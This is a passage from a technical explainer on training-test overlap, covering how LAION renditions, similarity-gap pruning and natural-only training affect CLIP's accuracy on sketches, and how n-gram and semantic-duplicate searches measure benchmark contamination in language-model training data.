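| ImageNet-Sketch | 1.2 | 3.7 | 4.9 | 67.9 | 85.3 | 93.7 |

At the strict thresholds, most of LAION-200M counts as ambiguous, but so does most of ImageNet. Images usually count as ambiguous just because neither classifier was confident enough.

The 7.9% for LAION is therefore far below the true share of renditions. On the test set, the rendition classifier found only 41% of them (its recall *R*) and wrongly accepted about 0.4% of the other images (its false-positive rate *F*). If it accepts a share *r* of a dataset, the true share *s* is roughly

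$$s=\frac{r-F}{R-F}=\frac{0.079-0.004}{0.41-0.004}\approx 0.18$$

That would be about 37 million renditions, more than twice the lower bound. The hand labels suggest a higher share, 26%. The paper describes the labelled images as random, but the two figures should agree more closely if they were. The sample may therefore contain a larger share of renditions than LAION as a whole. On either estimate, LAION-200M contains tens of millions of renditions.

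ImageNet's own training set contains some of them. Even the strict estimate of 0.4% comes to about 5,000 images, or five per class on average, so the annotators evidently missed some.

The test sets also mix natural images with renditions. In hand-labeled samples, 4.9% of ImageNet-Sketch images and 2.2% of ImageNet-R images were natural. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also examined DomainNet, a collection of images in six styles, and found more mixing. In their samples, 11% of the "real" images were renditions, while 10% of the "painting" images and 13% of the "infograph" images were natural. A model trained only on photographs therefore gets some credit for recognizing photographs in sets meant to test other styles.

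### How many images pass the filter by mistake

Mayilvahanan and colleagues built two training sets, LAION-Natural (56.7 million images) and LAION-Rendition (15.7 million images), from the images that passed the strict thresholds. Researchers who train a model on LAION-Natural to test whether it can handle an unseen style need to know how many of the dataset's images aren't natural.

The test set gives an estimate, but the classifier's 95% precision there doesn't carry over directly, because only a third of the test images are natural. The classifier accepted 440 (44%) of the 1,000 natural images. At 95% precision, it would also have accepted about 23 of the 2,000 other images, or 1.16%.

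Natural images are more common in LAION. Among the 13,000 training labels, 56% were natural. Out of 10,000 such images, the classifier would accept 44% of the 5,600 natural ones and 1.16% of the 4,400 others:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{0.44\times 5600}{0.44\times 5600+0.0116\times 4400}\approx\frac{2464}{2515}\approx 0.98$$

About 2% of LAION-Natural may therefore not be natural. That is roughly 1.1 million images, almost as many as in ImageNet's training set.

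The estimate is rough. It rises to about 1.5 million if 49% of LAION is natural, as in the full set of 19,000 labels, and falls to about 950,000 with the default estimate of 61%. The calculation also relies on only 23 mistakes in the test set, so chance alone could make the result a third lower or 50% higher. Requiring both classifiers to agree may have removed some of the errors. Many of the remaining images are probably ambiguous cases, such as collages, rather than clear drawings.

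LAION-Natural is still far cleaner than LAION-200M, and CLIP models trained on it did much worse on renditions than models trained on random LAION images. But it does contain a very small number of renditions, so it would be too strong to claim that a model trained on it had been exposed to none.

The same calculation is less reliable when the target images are rare. In ImageNet-R, the strict threshold labelled 3.6% of the images as natural, or about 1,070. Hand labelling put the share at only 2.2%, which would be about 660 images in the full set. The strict estimate, which is meant to be a lower bound, is therefore probably too high here. When 98% of the images in a dataset are not photographs, even a small error rate on those images can produce more false positives than there are real photographs.

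### Collecting a domain and removing it

A threshold set for 98% precision suits a researcher who wants to collect images from a domain. Each accepted image is very likely to belong, and LAION contains so many suitable images that missing more than half of them matters little. The same threshold also works for showing that a domain is present, since nearly all of the 15.7 million images the classifier labels as renditions are correctly labeled.

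This threshold is wrong for *removing* a domain. A researcher who deleted those 15.7 million images from LAION-200M would be wrong to call the rest free of renditions. With a recall of 41%, the classifier would have missed 59% of the renditions, or about 22 million if there were 37 million to begin with.

To remove renditions, a researcher needs high recall, even if this means deleting many photographs by mistake. A threshold that caught 99% of 37 million renditions would leave 370,000. Mayilvahanan and colleagues reached a similar result by keeping only images classified as natural with high confidence. This discards ambiguous images, but also many good photographs. If 56% of LAION-200M is natural, LAION-Natural contains only about half of those natural images.

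The photographs the classifier keeps may not be typical. It is most confident about images with obvious photographic texture, so it may keep close-ups of animals more often than smooth, plain objects. Mayilvahanan and colleagues didn't control which objects appear in each set, and they expect the objects in LAION-Natural and LAION-Rendition to differ. A model trained on one set might therefore do badly on a class because of missing subjects as well as missing styles. Comparing LAION-Natural with a random subset of LAION of the same size doesn't remove this problem, but counting the images of each class in both would show how large it is.

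The classifier was also used to clean the test sets, which cut ImageNet-Sketch from 50,889 images to 34,564 and ImageNet-R from 30,000 to 15,847. The standard validation set lost almost two-thirds of its images and 15 of its 1,000 classes. Accuracy on a cleaned set isn't directly comparable with published accuracy on the original, because the classifier may have kept easier or harder images than average.

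Researchers can check any filtering method by inspecting a random sample of the images it keeps. If they inspect *n* images and find no renditions, they can be about 95% confident that the share of renditions is below 3/*n*. At the annotator's speed, inspecting 3,000 images would take three to four hours. Finding no renditions among them would put the upper limit for LAION-Natural at about 0.1%, or 57,000 images. Lowering that limit to 1,000 images would require inspecting about 170,000, so for a web-scale training set, inspection can show that a domain is rare but hardly ever that it is absent.

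## Removing similar images compared with removing a whole domain

Counting renditions shows that CLIP had drawings to learn from, but not how much of its accuracy depended on them. To measure that, researchers have to remove images from the training set, train a new model on the rest and repeat the test.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed training images in two ways, with results that seem to conflict. In 2023 they removed the LAION images that were closer to the test images than any image in ImageNet was, and CLIP kept most of its accuracy on sketches. In 2024 they trained CLIP only on natural images (photographs and realistic renders), and it lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions. The first experiment tested whether CLIP's accuracy depends on training images that are unusually close to the test images, while the second tested whether it depends on training images in the same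 style.

### Pruning to ImageNet's similarity gap

The 2023 method starts from the nearest-neighbour similarity of every test image *t* in a test set *T* to a training set *D*. Mayilvahanan and colleagues call the full set of these values the similarity gap:

$$S(D,T)=\{\,s(t,D) : t\in T\,\}$$

Each test image then has its own limit, which is its similarity to the nearest ImageNet image. A LAION image *x* stays in the training set only if it respects the limit of every test image:

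$$s(t,x)\le s(t,D_{\text{ref}})\quad\text{for all } t\in T$$

Suppose the test set has a dog sketch with a similarity limit of 0.70 and a lighthouse sketch with a limit of 0.50. A LAION dog sketch that scores 0.85 against the test dog is removed, and so is a lighthouse painting that scores 0.55 against the test lighthouse. A cat sketch that scores 0.65 against the dog and 0.40 against the lighthouse stays because both scores are below the limits, even though 0.65 is higher than the painting's 0.55.

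The limits only stop LAION from being closer than ImageNet. To make the two similarity gaps equal, the researchers also added ImageNet's training images to LAION-200M, with captions of the form "a photo of a {object class}". Each test image's nearest ImageNet neighbour was then always in the training set. They pruned this combined set for each of the six test sets separately and for all six at once, and trained a new CLIP ViT-B/32 each time:

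| Pruned for | Images removed | ImageNet-Sketch (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-Val (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 50.21 | 72.90 | 68.66 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8,342,783 | 44.78 | 69.35 | 68.34 |
| ImageNet-R | 5,735,749 | 46.92 | 69.48 | 68.71 |
| ImageNet-Val | 377,340 | 49.58 | 72.74 | 68.62 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 274,325 | 50.45 | 72.58 | 68.79 |
| ObjectNet | 266,025 | 50.14 | 72.82 | 68.75 |
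| ImageNet-A | 138,852 | 50.25 | 72.44 | 68.85 |
| All six (combined-pruned) | 12,352,759 | 44.12 | 67.88 | 68.05 |

Pruning for ImageNet-Sketch removed about 4% of the training images and lowered accuracy on the sketches by 5.4 percentage points. This drop is too large to be noise between training runs. The four models with the smallest cuts, each less than 0.2% of the images, scored between 49.58% and 50.45% on the sketches, so chance differences seem to be about half a point.

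The sketch-pruned model still did far better than its similarity to the test set would suggest. It scored 68.34% on ImageNet-Val and 44.78% on ImageNet-Sketch, where ordinary ImageNet models with the same ImageNet-Val accuracy would be expected to score about 14%. Its effective robustness was therefore about 31 points, compared with about 36 before pruning, so the removed images accounted for roughly 15% of CLIP's advantage on sketches.

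The result doesn't depend on the added ImageNet images. Without them, pruning for ImageNet-Sketch lowered accuracy on the sketches from 48.61% to 43.22%, and pruning for all six test sets lowered it to 41.97%.

The researchers concluded that high train–test similarity can't fully explain CLIP's performance, and that CLIP uses the scale and diversity of its data to learn features that generalize better. But they noted that sketches of other animals and objects remained in the training set, and said they weren't measuring how CLIP would do without a whole domain. Measuring that would have required a domain classifier, which they didn't have.

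### Training on natural images alone

In 2024 they built one, and used it to extract the 57 million images of LAION-Natural. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained CLIP ViT-B/32 from scratch on this set and on three others of the same size:

- **LAION-Rand** is a random sample of LAION-200M, with its usual mixture of natural images, renditions and ambiguous images.
- **LAION-Mix-13M** is LAION-Natural with 13 million of its images replaced by renditions.
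- **LAION-Mix-16M** is the same with 16 million replaced.

They averaged accuracy over five natural test sets (ImageNet-Val, ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A, ObjectNet and DomainNet's "real" images) and seven rendition test sets (ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R and DomainNet's other five styles). The cleaned versions of these test sets leave out images that the classifier didn't confidently assign to the intended domain.

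| Training set | Renditions, cleaned (%) | Renditions, original (%) | Natural, cleaned (%) | Natural, original (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 17.81 | 21.98 | 39.72 | 36.88 |
| LAION-Rand | 39.58 | 40.66 | 36.99 | 37.62 |
| LAION-Mix-13M | 40.78 | 40.48 | 38.97 | 37.28 |
| LAION-Mix-16M | 42.07 | 41.46 | 38.58 | 36.92 |

The model trained on natural images scored 17.81% on the cleaned renditions, less than half the 39.58% for the model trained on a random sample. Swapping in 13 million renditions raised accuracy to 40.78%, while accuracy on the cleaned natural images fell by less than one percentage point.

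The researchers repeated the comparison between natural and random images with 4, 16, 30 and 45 million images. At each size, they divided the natural-only model's accuracy by the random-sample model's accuracy. This ratio stayed around or above 1 for natural test sets and around 0.4 for most rendition test sets. Over this range, more data improved both models but did not close the gap between them.

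Effective robustness showed the same pattern. On ImageNet-A, ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet, the models trained only on natural images were about as robust as models trained on LAION-200M. On ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, they were much closer to the trend line for models trained on ImageNet. Training only on natural images therefore did not make CLIP worse in general.

### Most renditions survived the pruning

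The domain classifier's results also explain why CLIP did so well in 2023, since pruning had left most of the detected renditions in the training data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues ran the classifier on the combined-pruned set, in the version without the added ImageNet images. At the strict threshold, it labelled 6.40% of the 187.5 million images as renditions, or about 12.0 million (the paper's text gives "around 11 million"). At the same threshold, it had found about 15.8 million in LAION-200M, so about 76% remained after pruning. At the default threshold, about 80% remained.

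The true number was probably much higher. The same correction for missed renditions that gave 37 million for LAION-200M would raise the estimate for the pruned set to about 28 million.

Many of these drawings remained because similarity-gap pruning removes only images near particular test images. A drawing of something outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes may not be close to any test image. A drawing of a dog can also remain if ImageNet's training set contains an image equally close to the test image. That training set has at least 5,000 renditions. When one of them is the nearest neighbour of a test sketch, LAION sketches that are just as close to that test sketch can stay.

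The pruned set still contained at least 12 million renditions. In the 2024 experiment, 13 million were enough to raise CLIP from 17.81% to the level of a model trained on random web data. The renditions left in the pruned set were less similar to the test images than those swapped into LAION-Mix, which included close matches, so each may have been less useful. But their presence makes it much less surprising that CLIP could still recognize sketches.

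Mayilvahanan and colleagues write that the 2024 results directly challenge their 2023 conclusions. The new results undermine the idea that the pruned model had learned to recognize sketches from a broad variety of other images, with little help from sketches, but the 2023 measurements still hold. Removing the LAION images that were closer to the test images than ImageNet's lowered accuracy by only about five points, so those particular images still don't explain most of CLIP's accuracy.

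The claim that CLIP generalizes further than an ImageNet model is harder to settle. After pruning, the two models' training sets had equally close nearest neighbours to the test images, and CLIP still did much better, which supports the claim. However, nearest-neighbour similarity doesn't measure how many similar images a training set has, and the pruned LAION set still had 68 times as many as ImageNet just inside the similarity limit for ImageNet-Sketch.

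The accuracies from the two years can't be compared directly. The 44.78% from 2023 is for a model trained on more than 190 million images and tested on all of ImageNet-Sketch. The 17.81% from 2024 is for a model trained on 57 million images and averaged over seven cleaned test sets, some of them much harder. Subtracting one from the other would mix the effect of removing renditions with the effects of a smaller training set and a different test. Comparing each result with its own baseline is safer. The 2023 model lost about 11% of its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch after pruning, and the 2024 model lost 55% of its accuracy on the cleaned rendition sets when trained without renditions.

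### Checking what else the removal changed

A removal experiment can change more than the property that researchers want to study. Most simply, it shrinks the training set, and a model trained on fewer images usually does worse. LAION-Natural is less than a third as large as LAION-200M, so comparing it with all of LAION-200M would have exaggerated the effect of losing renditions. Using a random sample of 57 million images for the comparison avoids this.

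The main 2023 experiment has no such control, because the researchers didn't retrain the model after removing 8.3 million random images. They did use random removal for the study's much larger cuts. Removing 8.3 million images at random would probably have reduced accuracy only slightly. When the researchers removed internal duplicates from LAION-400M, which cut the dataset by about half, accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell by less than a point. Duplicates are the least useful images to keep, so this isn't a perfect substitute for random removal, but it makes a drop of 5.4 points from losing 4% of the data at random very unlikely.

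Cleaning the test sets made the effect clearer. The natural-only model scored 21.98% on the original rendition sets and 17.81% on the cleaned ones, while the random-sample model's accuracy changed by only about a point. This is expected if photographs in the rendition sets had been raising the natural-only model's score. Cleaning may also have changed how difficult the tests were, but all models were tested on the same sets. The gap between the two models was large both before and after cleaning, with the natural-only model scoring about 54% as high as the random-sample model on the original sets and 45% as high on the cleaned ones.

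**Class balance** is a more serious problem, because the researchers didn't control which objects LAION-Natural contains. The natural test sets provide a partial check because they have the same classes as the rendition sets. On the cleaned natural images, the natural-only model scored 39.72% and the random-sample model 36.99%. If LAION-Natural had been missing many of the tested objects, the natural-only model's accuracy should have fallen there too. An average can still hide problems with individual classes, especially objects that appear on the web mostly as drawings. Comparing accuracy class by class, or matching the number of images per class before training, would address this.

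The swap-in design separates the effect of renditions from that of ambiguous images. LAION-Natural leaves out renditions, but also collages, images of text and everything else the classifier couldn't place confidently. LAION-Rand contains all of these, so either group could have caused the 22-point gap between the models trained on the two datasets. LAION-Mix-13M adds renditions but not the ambiguous images, and the model trained on it was slightly more accurate than the one trained on LAION-Rand. It also has 13 million fewer natural images than LAION-Natural, so extra data can't explain the gain.

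This shows that renditions are enough to restore the lost accuracy, but it doesn't show that the ambiguous images are useless. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect ambiguous images that combine natural and rendition elements, such as a photograph with a large drawing in it, to help considerably. They didn't test this, and the obvious way to do so would be to swap 13 million ambiguous images into LAION-Natural.

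The filter could also have caused some of the drop in accuracy by keeping an unusual selection of photographs. To check for leakage in ImageNet, the researchers applied the same classifier to ImageNet's training set, at a looser threshold of 90% precision. They kept about a million natural images and trained ResNet-50 networks on them. These networks did about as well on both natural images and renditions as networks trained on equally large random samples of ImageNet. Because ImageNet contains few renditions, this suggests that filtering alone does little to lower accuracy, at least at that threshold. It also suggests that the few drawings in ImageNet don't contribute much to its models' accuracy on sketches.

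### Holding out one style or one class–style pair

LAION-Natural removes all styles of drawing at once, so it can't show whether a model that has seen paintings and clip art but no sketches could recognize a sketch, or whether a model that has seen sketches of cats could recognize a sketch of a dog. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues studied both questions in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025), using much smaller training sets that they could control more precisely.

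They started with ImageNet-Captions, a set of mostly natural images with captions, and added images from DomainNet. They chose 15 of DomainNet's 345 classes, including banana, lion, penguin and saxophone, and tested the models only on images of these classes in one style. The models still had to choose among all 345 names. The researchers then varied what the training data contained, while keeping the size of the training sets and their mixture of classes similar. The table shows average accuracy over three training runs:

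| Training data | Clip art (%) | Infographic (%) | Painting (%) | Quickdraw (%) | Sketch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly natural images | 20.3 | 11.8 | 34.1 | 0.8 | 19.5 |
| Natural images and the four other styles | 27.4 | 13.6 | 33.8 | 4.8 | 30.1 |
| Natural images and the tested style, without the 15 classes | 17.1 | 10.8 | 31.4 | 2.0 | 19.2 |
| All styles, but without the 15 classes in the tested style | 27.6 | 12.7 | 34.6 | 1.7 | 28.1 |
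| All styles and classes | 36.6 | 18.8 | 41.8 | 51.5 | 44.3 |

Training on other styles, with DomainNet's sketches left out, raised accuracy on sketches from 19.5% to 30.1%. This is real generalization to a held-out style, but the style wasn't entirely new. When the researchers added styles one at a time, clip art and paintings improved accuracy on sketches, while infographics and quickdraw images (very simple doodles) helped little or slightly reduced it. Clip art and sketches can look very similar, so whether a sketch is "unseen" for a model trained on clip art depends on how finely one divides the styles.

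When the training data already included all the other styles, adding sketches of the other 330 classes lowered accuracy from 30.1% to 28.1%. The drop is larger than the spread between runs (1.4 and 0.8 points), so the extra sketches may have done slight harm, but three runs with them and three without are too few to be sure.

Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned a shortcut. If every training sketch shows one of 330 classes, the model may learn to answer with one of those 330 names whenever it sees a sketch. To test this, they replaced the training sketches with ImageNet-Sketch images of objects that weren't among the 345 possible answers. Accuracy rose from 28.1% to 36.9%. Without the other styles, it rose from 19.2% to 27.1%.

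A class–style test can make a model look worse at combining classes and styles than it is. Suppose a training set contains sketches of 900 of ImageNet's classes and the test uses sketches of the other 100. A model may do badly because it is biased toward the 900 classes that had sketches in training, even if it could otherwise recognize the objects. Researchers should check whether the model's wrong answers come mostly from those 900 classes. They could also repeat the test with only the 100 missing classes as possible answers. This makes guessing easier, so a comparison model needs the same restricted list.

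CLIP failed to generalize across classes in the quickdraw style. With all the styles in training, it recognized 50.7% of quickdraw images from classes it had seen in that style, but only 1.7% from the 15 classes it hadn't. It learned to recognize the doodles without connecting them to what it had learned from other images. Removing the names of styles from the training captions didn't help, and accuracy on the unseen classes was 0.7%. A good result for one held-out style is therefore weak evidence that a model will do well on another.

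The experiments also show how easily a "held-out" domain can re-enter the training data through another dataset. When the researchers used CC12M, a larger web dataset, as the source of mostly natural images, the model scored 48.3% on the sketches without training on any DomainNet sketches. The equivalent model based on ImageNet-Captions scored 19.6%. The researchers say CC12M contains many sketches and clip art images. Its larger number of photographs probably helped as well, but the 48.3% clearly doesn't measure generalization from photographs alone.

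### What the smaller experiments say about the larger ones

Kempf and colleagues suggest that the 2023 pruning result could be an example of compositional generalization, meaning that CLIP combined classes it had learned from some images with styles it had learned from others. Their model whose only training sketches showed unrelated objects reached 83% of the accuracy of the model trained on everything (36.9% compared with 44.3%), which is similar to the 89% of baseline accuracy that the sketch-pruned model from 2023 reached.

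The results without renditions are even closer. In the small experiment, a model trained mostly on natural images reached 44% of the full model's accuracy on sketches. A model trained on LAION-Natural reached 45% of the random-sample model's accuracy on renditions. The near-identical figures are partly a coincidence, since the data and tests are so different. But in both experiments, accuracy fell a lot when drawings were missing from the training data and much less when only the most relevant drawings were missing.

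The parallel with pruning is imperfect because the small experiment left out every DomainNet sketch of the tested classes, while similarity-gap pruning left out only the closest images. Sketches of dogs could therefore remain in LAION and help directly with the test dogs. Kempf and colleagues say that further analysis is needed to exclude other factors. One way would be to count the images of each class in each style that remain after pruning, then remove all the sketches of some classes and retrain.

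In the 2024 study, Mayilvahanan and colleagues also added renditions to fixed sets of natural images. Models that started with more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions. This fits the idea of combining, since the natural images apparently taught the models something about the objects that they could use once they had seen some renditions. Still, a small number of renditions improved accuracy on renditions more than a much larger number of extra natural images did.

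### How far the removal results extend

The natural-only CLIP model averaged 17.81% accuracy on the rendition test sets, while guessing would give less than 1% on each. Some of that accuracy may come from the small share of LAION-Natural that isn't natural, since even a few renditions in the training data can raise accuracy considerably. The figure is therefore more likely to overestimate than underestimate what the model could do with no renditions at all. But it is too high to support a claim that CLIP can't recognize objects in an unseen style. The results support the narrower claim that most of CLIP's accuracy on renditions at this scale depends on having trained on renditions.

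These researchers also tested only one pair of domains, natural images and renditions, with tens of millions of images. They expect the same for other domains, because any domain can be present in web data without anyone noticing, but the size of the effect could be very different. In the small experiments, accuracy on paintings was about the same with or without the other styles, while accuracy on quickdraw images was close to zero unless the model had seen the tested classes in that style. To study a shift such as a new hospital or a new camera, researchers would need another set of labels and another classifier, and people may not be able to tell the domains apart by eye.

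The 2024 experiments also used only one CLIP architecture. They stopped at 57 million images because LAION-200M had no more natural images that passed the filter. The ratio was steady from 4 to 57 million images, so the gap plausibly persists in larger models, but the experiments don't show what happens with billions of images. Kempf and colleagues tried other image encoders, other base datasets and SigLIP's training objective. More styles generally helped in these tests too, but sometimes only slightly. With a small vision transformer, adding the other styles raised accuracy on sketches from 5.9% to 8.2%.

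The computing time and storage required limit how often anyone can repeat these experiments. Training about 28 CLIP models for the 2024 study took about 8,000 GPU hours on A100s, or nearly 300 per model, and the datasets needed about 18 terabytes of storage. The study by Kempf and colleagues took about 25,000 hours on smaller consumer GPUs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues said they would release the trained models, datasets and domain classifiers, which would let others compare the natural-only and random-sample models on a new test set without training anything.

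Even a perfect removal experiment tests a new model rather than the one the original claim was about. If retraining without renditions halves accuracy, that result shows that this kind of model, trained this way, needs renditions to reach its original accuracy. This is good evidence about OpenAI's CLIP, which has a similar design and probably similar data, but much weaker evidence about a model with a different training objective or several rounds of training.

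*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) uses less compute by starting from an existing CLIP model. It argues that earlier studies offered no tractable way to test CLIP after selectively removing contaminating knowledge. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, CLIP lost accuracy on datasets that scored as more OOD relative to ImageNet, which the paper describes as consistent with domain contamination. This evidence is indirect. Fine-tuning on photographs could make a model forget how to recognize drawings whether it learned that skill from drawings or from photographs, and only retraining without the drawings can distinguish the two cases.

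## Measuring similarity between texts

As with CLIP, researchers testing a language model need to know how close the test questions are to its training data. Text is easier to compare in one way, because a program can count shared words without an encoder. But two texts can pose the same problem without sharing a phrase, and training on one may help a model solve the other.

### Counting shared words

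The simplest measures count the n-grams, or runs of *n* consecutive words, that two texts share. The DatologyAI team used 4-grams to measure overlap, the fraction of the test item's n-grams that also occur in the training text. Jaccard similarity (*J*), which the Keye Team applied to image hashes, instead divides the number of shared n-grams by the number of distinct n-grams in the two texts combined. Maximum Jaccard similarity, a nearest-neighbour score, is the highest *J* between a test item and any training text.

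For example, a benchmark of short programming tasks called MBPP includes "Write a function to find the volume of a sphere." Two possible training texts compare with it as follows:

| Training text | *J*, single words | *J*, pairs of words | Shared 8-grams |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Write a function to find the volume of a cube." | 0.80 | 0.80 | 2 of 3 |
| "Given a ball's radius, compute how much space it fills." | 0.06 | 0 | 0 of 3 |

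The text about the cube scores 0.80 even though it is a different problem from the test item. The paraphrase is the same problem, but the only word it shares with the test item is "a".

Developers still use n-gram matches to remove benchmark questions from training data. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, searched for training documents that shared an 8-gram with a benchmark item. It acknowledges that this search misses paraphrases and translations. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) describes a training corpus translated into 36 languages. For a controlled experiment, it ran an n-gram check on the English documents before translating them, but it released the full corpus unfiltered.

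### What low word overlap rules out

Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, trained small classifiers to detect unsafe requests to chatbots, using one of three datasets for training and the others for testing. They used maximum Jaccard similarity to check whether the test prompts were new, and describe the similarity as low for every combination. With ToxicChat as the training set, 99% of WildGuard's test prompts scored below 0.3. But with WildGuard as the training set, only 58% of the AEGIS test prompts did, and 10.2% scored 0.9 or higher.

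These figures use single words and leave out common ones such as "the", so two short prompts could match by chance. With pairs of words and nothing left out, 8.8% of the AEGIS prompts still scored at least 0.9, so most of the matches must be near-copies. WildGuard's makers merged several existing collections, which may explain the overlap. Testing the classifier again without these prompts would show how much they helped. The other prompts aren't necessarily unfamiliar, since a reworded request for the same thing could score close to zero.

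Zhao, Fountas and Wang (2026), in *Can Large Language Model Agents Learn by Watching Tutorial Videos?*, built a system that turns chess tutorials into a kind of textbook for a language model to consult. The system learned from 48 videos, and they tested it on 110 questions about 24 others. They compared the test questions with 174 training questions and 2,564 chunks of subtitles, using four measures: word-pair overlap, Jaccard similarity, a cosine score that gives rare words more weight, and another cosine score that treats words as related if they tend to occur in the same texts. No test question scored 0.8 or higher on any measure.

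For the subtitles, a Jaccard score of 0.8 was almost impossible. If a question has 30 different words and a subtitle chunk has 120, *J* is at most 30/120, or 0.25, even when the chunk contains the whole question. The training questions are a fairer comparison because they are probably closer in length to the test questions. Their average maximum Jaccard similarity was 0.39.

The comparison with training questions supports Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that the system didn't simply reuse those questions. However, the check compared only text, and each test question also comes with a video frame. The training and test videos cover the same 12 chess openings, and games with the same opening often pass through the same positions, so a test question could show a board that the system had already studied. Testing on the same openings suits a study of whether a system can learn a subject from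 tutorials, but it wouldn't support a claim about unfamiliar openings.

### Searching for semantic duplicates

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for matches that word counts miss. They call a training item a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. Semantic duplicates include paraphrases and more general problems. For example, one MBPP task asks whether two lists share any element, and a matching training example asks for all the shared elements. They call training on semantic duplicates soft contamination.

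They searched the data of Olmo 3, a language model with public training data, in four steps:

1. They embedded all of the post-training data (the examples used to turn the base model into an assistant) and a 1% sample of the pretraining data, using a text encoder called llama-embed-nemotron-8B.
2. For each benchmark item, they found the 0.1% of texts in each of five datasets with the highest cosine similarity. From these they took either the top 100 or a random 100.
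3. For two programming benchmarks, MBPP and CodeForces, Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged whether each pair was a semantic duplicate.
4. The larger Gemini 3 Pro checked the pairs that Flash had accepted.

For the other two benchmarks, they inspected the closest matches themselves.

| Benchmark | Content | Found in the data searched |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP | Short programming tasks | Semantic duplicates of 100% of the test items |
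| CodeForces | Competition programming problems | Semantic duplicates of 75.9% |
| ZebraLogic | Logic-grid puzzles | Exact copies of at least 49.5%, few semantic duplicates |
| MuSR | Murder mysteries | None |

The ZebraLogic copies were in reinforcement learning data, and Olmo's developers have since fixed the error. Among the CodeForces duplicates, only about a quarter were near-verbatim copies or paraphrases in the same language. Another 63.2% were different problems that the same algorithm solves.

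Standard filters caught few of these duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues ran several published methods on the confirmed pairs, and together they removed 10.87% for CodeForces and 0.57% for MBPP. These figures may understate how well the filters work, because Olmo's developers had already filtered the data and may have removed the copies that were easiest to detect.

The researchers tested the Flash judge on 190 pairs they had labelled by hand. It accepted at least 96% of the pairs they considered exact or equivalent, but missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs in which the training problem was more general. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of non-duplicates. The researchers therefore call their prevalence figures lower bounds.

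This is doubtful for the share of problems with *at least one* duplicate. Each CodeForces problem had up to 500 candidates, 100 from each dataset. If the judges wrongly accepted just 0.5% of them, a problem with 500 candidates and no duplicates would have a 92% chance of appearing to have one. The check by Gemini 3 Pro should have reduced such errors, but 190 labelled pairs are too few to measure a rate that low.

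This problem has less effect on results that count only the closest match. About 90% of MBPP tasks had a semantic duplicate as their closest match, so duplicates of MBPP are common. For CodeForces the share was 28.4%, which is a safer lower bound than 75.9%.

A training text can correctly match a task and still contain a wrong solution. One match for the sphere task was a C function that multiplies (4/3) by π and the cube of the radius. C rounds 4/3 down to 1 when both numbers are integers, so the function returns the wrong volume. The Flash judge had instructions to compare the tasks and ignore the solutions.

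### Training on the duplicates

To measure the effect of duplicates, Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks in half. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, the "seen" items, and tested it on the original questions from both halves. They also tested it on a related benchmark: TrueDetective for MuSR, ARC-Challenge for ZebraLogic and HumanEval for MBPP.

The researchers made the semantic duplicates themselves. Each MuSR mystery comes from a tree of facts, so they could write a new story from the same tree or change facts that don't affect the solution. They reworded or reordered the ZebraLogic puzzles or changed their themes. For MBPP, they had a model write new solutions. Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, wrote step-by-step answers for the training examples.

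| Benchmark and training data | Seen half (%) | Held-out half (%) | Related benchmark (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, no fine-tuning | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR, exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR, semantic duplicates (most altered) | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
| MuSR, similar non-duplicates | – | 68.6 | 25.1 |
| ZebraLogic, no fine-tuning | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
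| ZebraLogic, paraphrases | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| ZebraLogic, similar non-duplicates | – | 22.9 | – |
| MBPP, no fine-tuning | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| MBPP, exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| MBPP, similar non-duplicates | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

On MuSR, semantic duplicates raised accuracy by more than 20 percentage points on both halves, about as much as exact copies did. On MBPP, exact copies mostly helped with the copied tasks, while semantic duplicates raised scores on both halves by 7 to 9 points. On ZebraLogic, paraphrases made little difference, and combining all three kinds of change lowered accuracy by more than 8 points. The ZebraLogic results are hard to interpret because Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of the puzzles.

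The MBPP result for exact copies resembles a pretraining result in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*. Small language models, with up to 344 million parameters, scored higher on a mathematics test when their web training data included copies of it, but the paper attributes the gain to superficial memorization.

Spiesberger and colleagues use the term "shallow generalization" for gains that extend to held-out items of the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. The evidence that gains don't extend to related benchmarks is weak, as they partly acknowledge. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24%, so the test may be too hard for it to show improvement. ARC-Challenge contains science questions, which have little to do with logic puzzles. HumanEval is the best match of the three, since it also tests short programming tasks.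 Accuracy on it rose by 11.7 points, more than on MBPP itself.

### Similar embeddings without the same problem

As an important control, shown in the "similar non-duplicates" rows, the researchers fine-tuned Olmo 3 on the training texts whose embeddings were closest to the benchmark items, excluding semantic duplicates. If similar topics and vocabulary were enough to improve performance, accuracy should have risen on all the benchmarks. It rose by 2.6 points on MuSR and 2.4 on MBPP, both within the range of chance, and fell by 14 points on ZebraLogic. The researchers conclude that similarity of topic doesn't explain the gains from duplicates.

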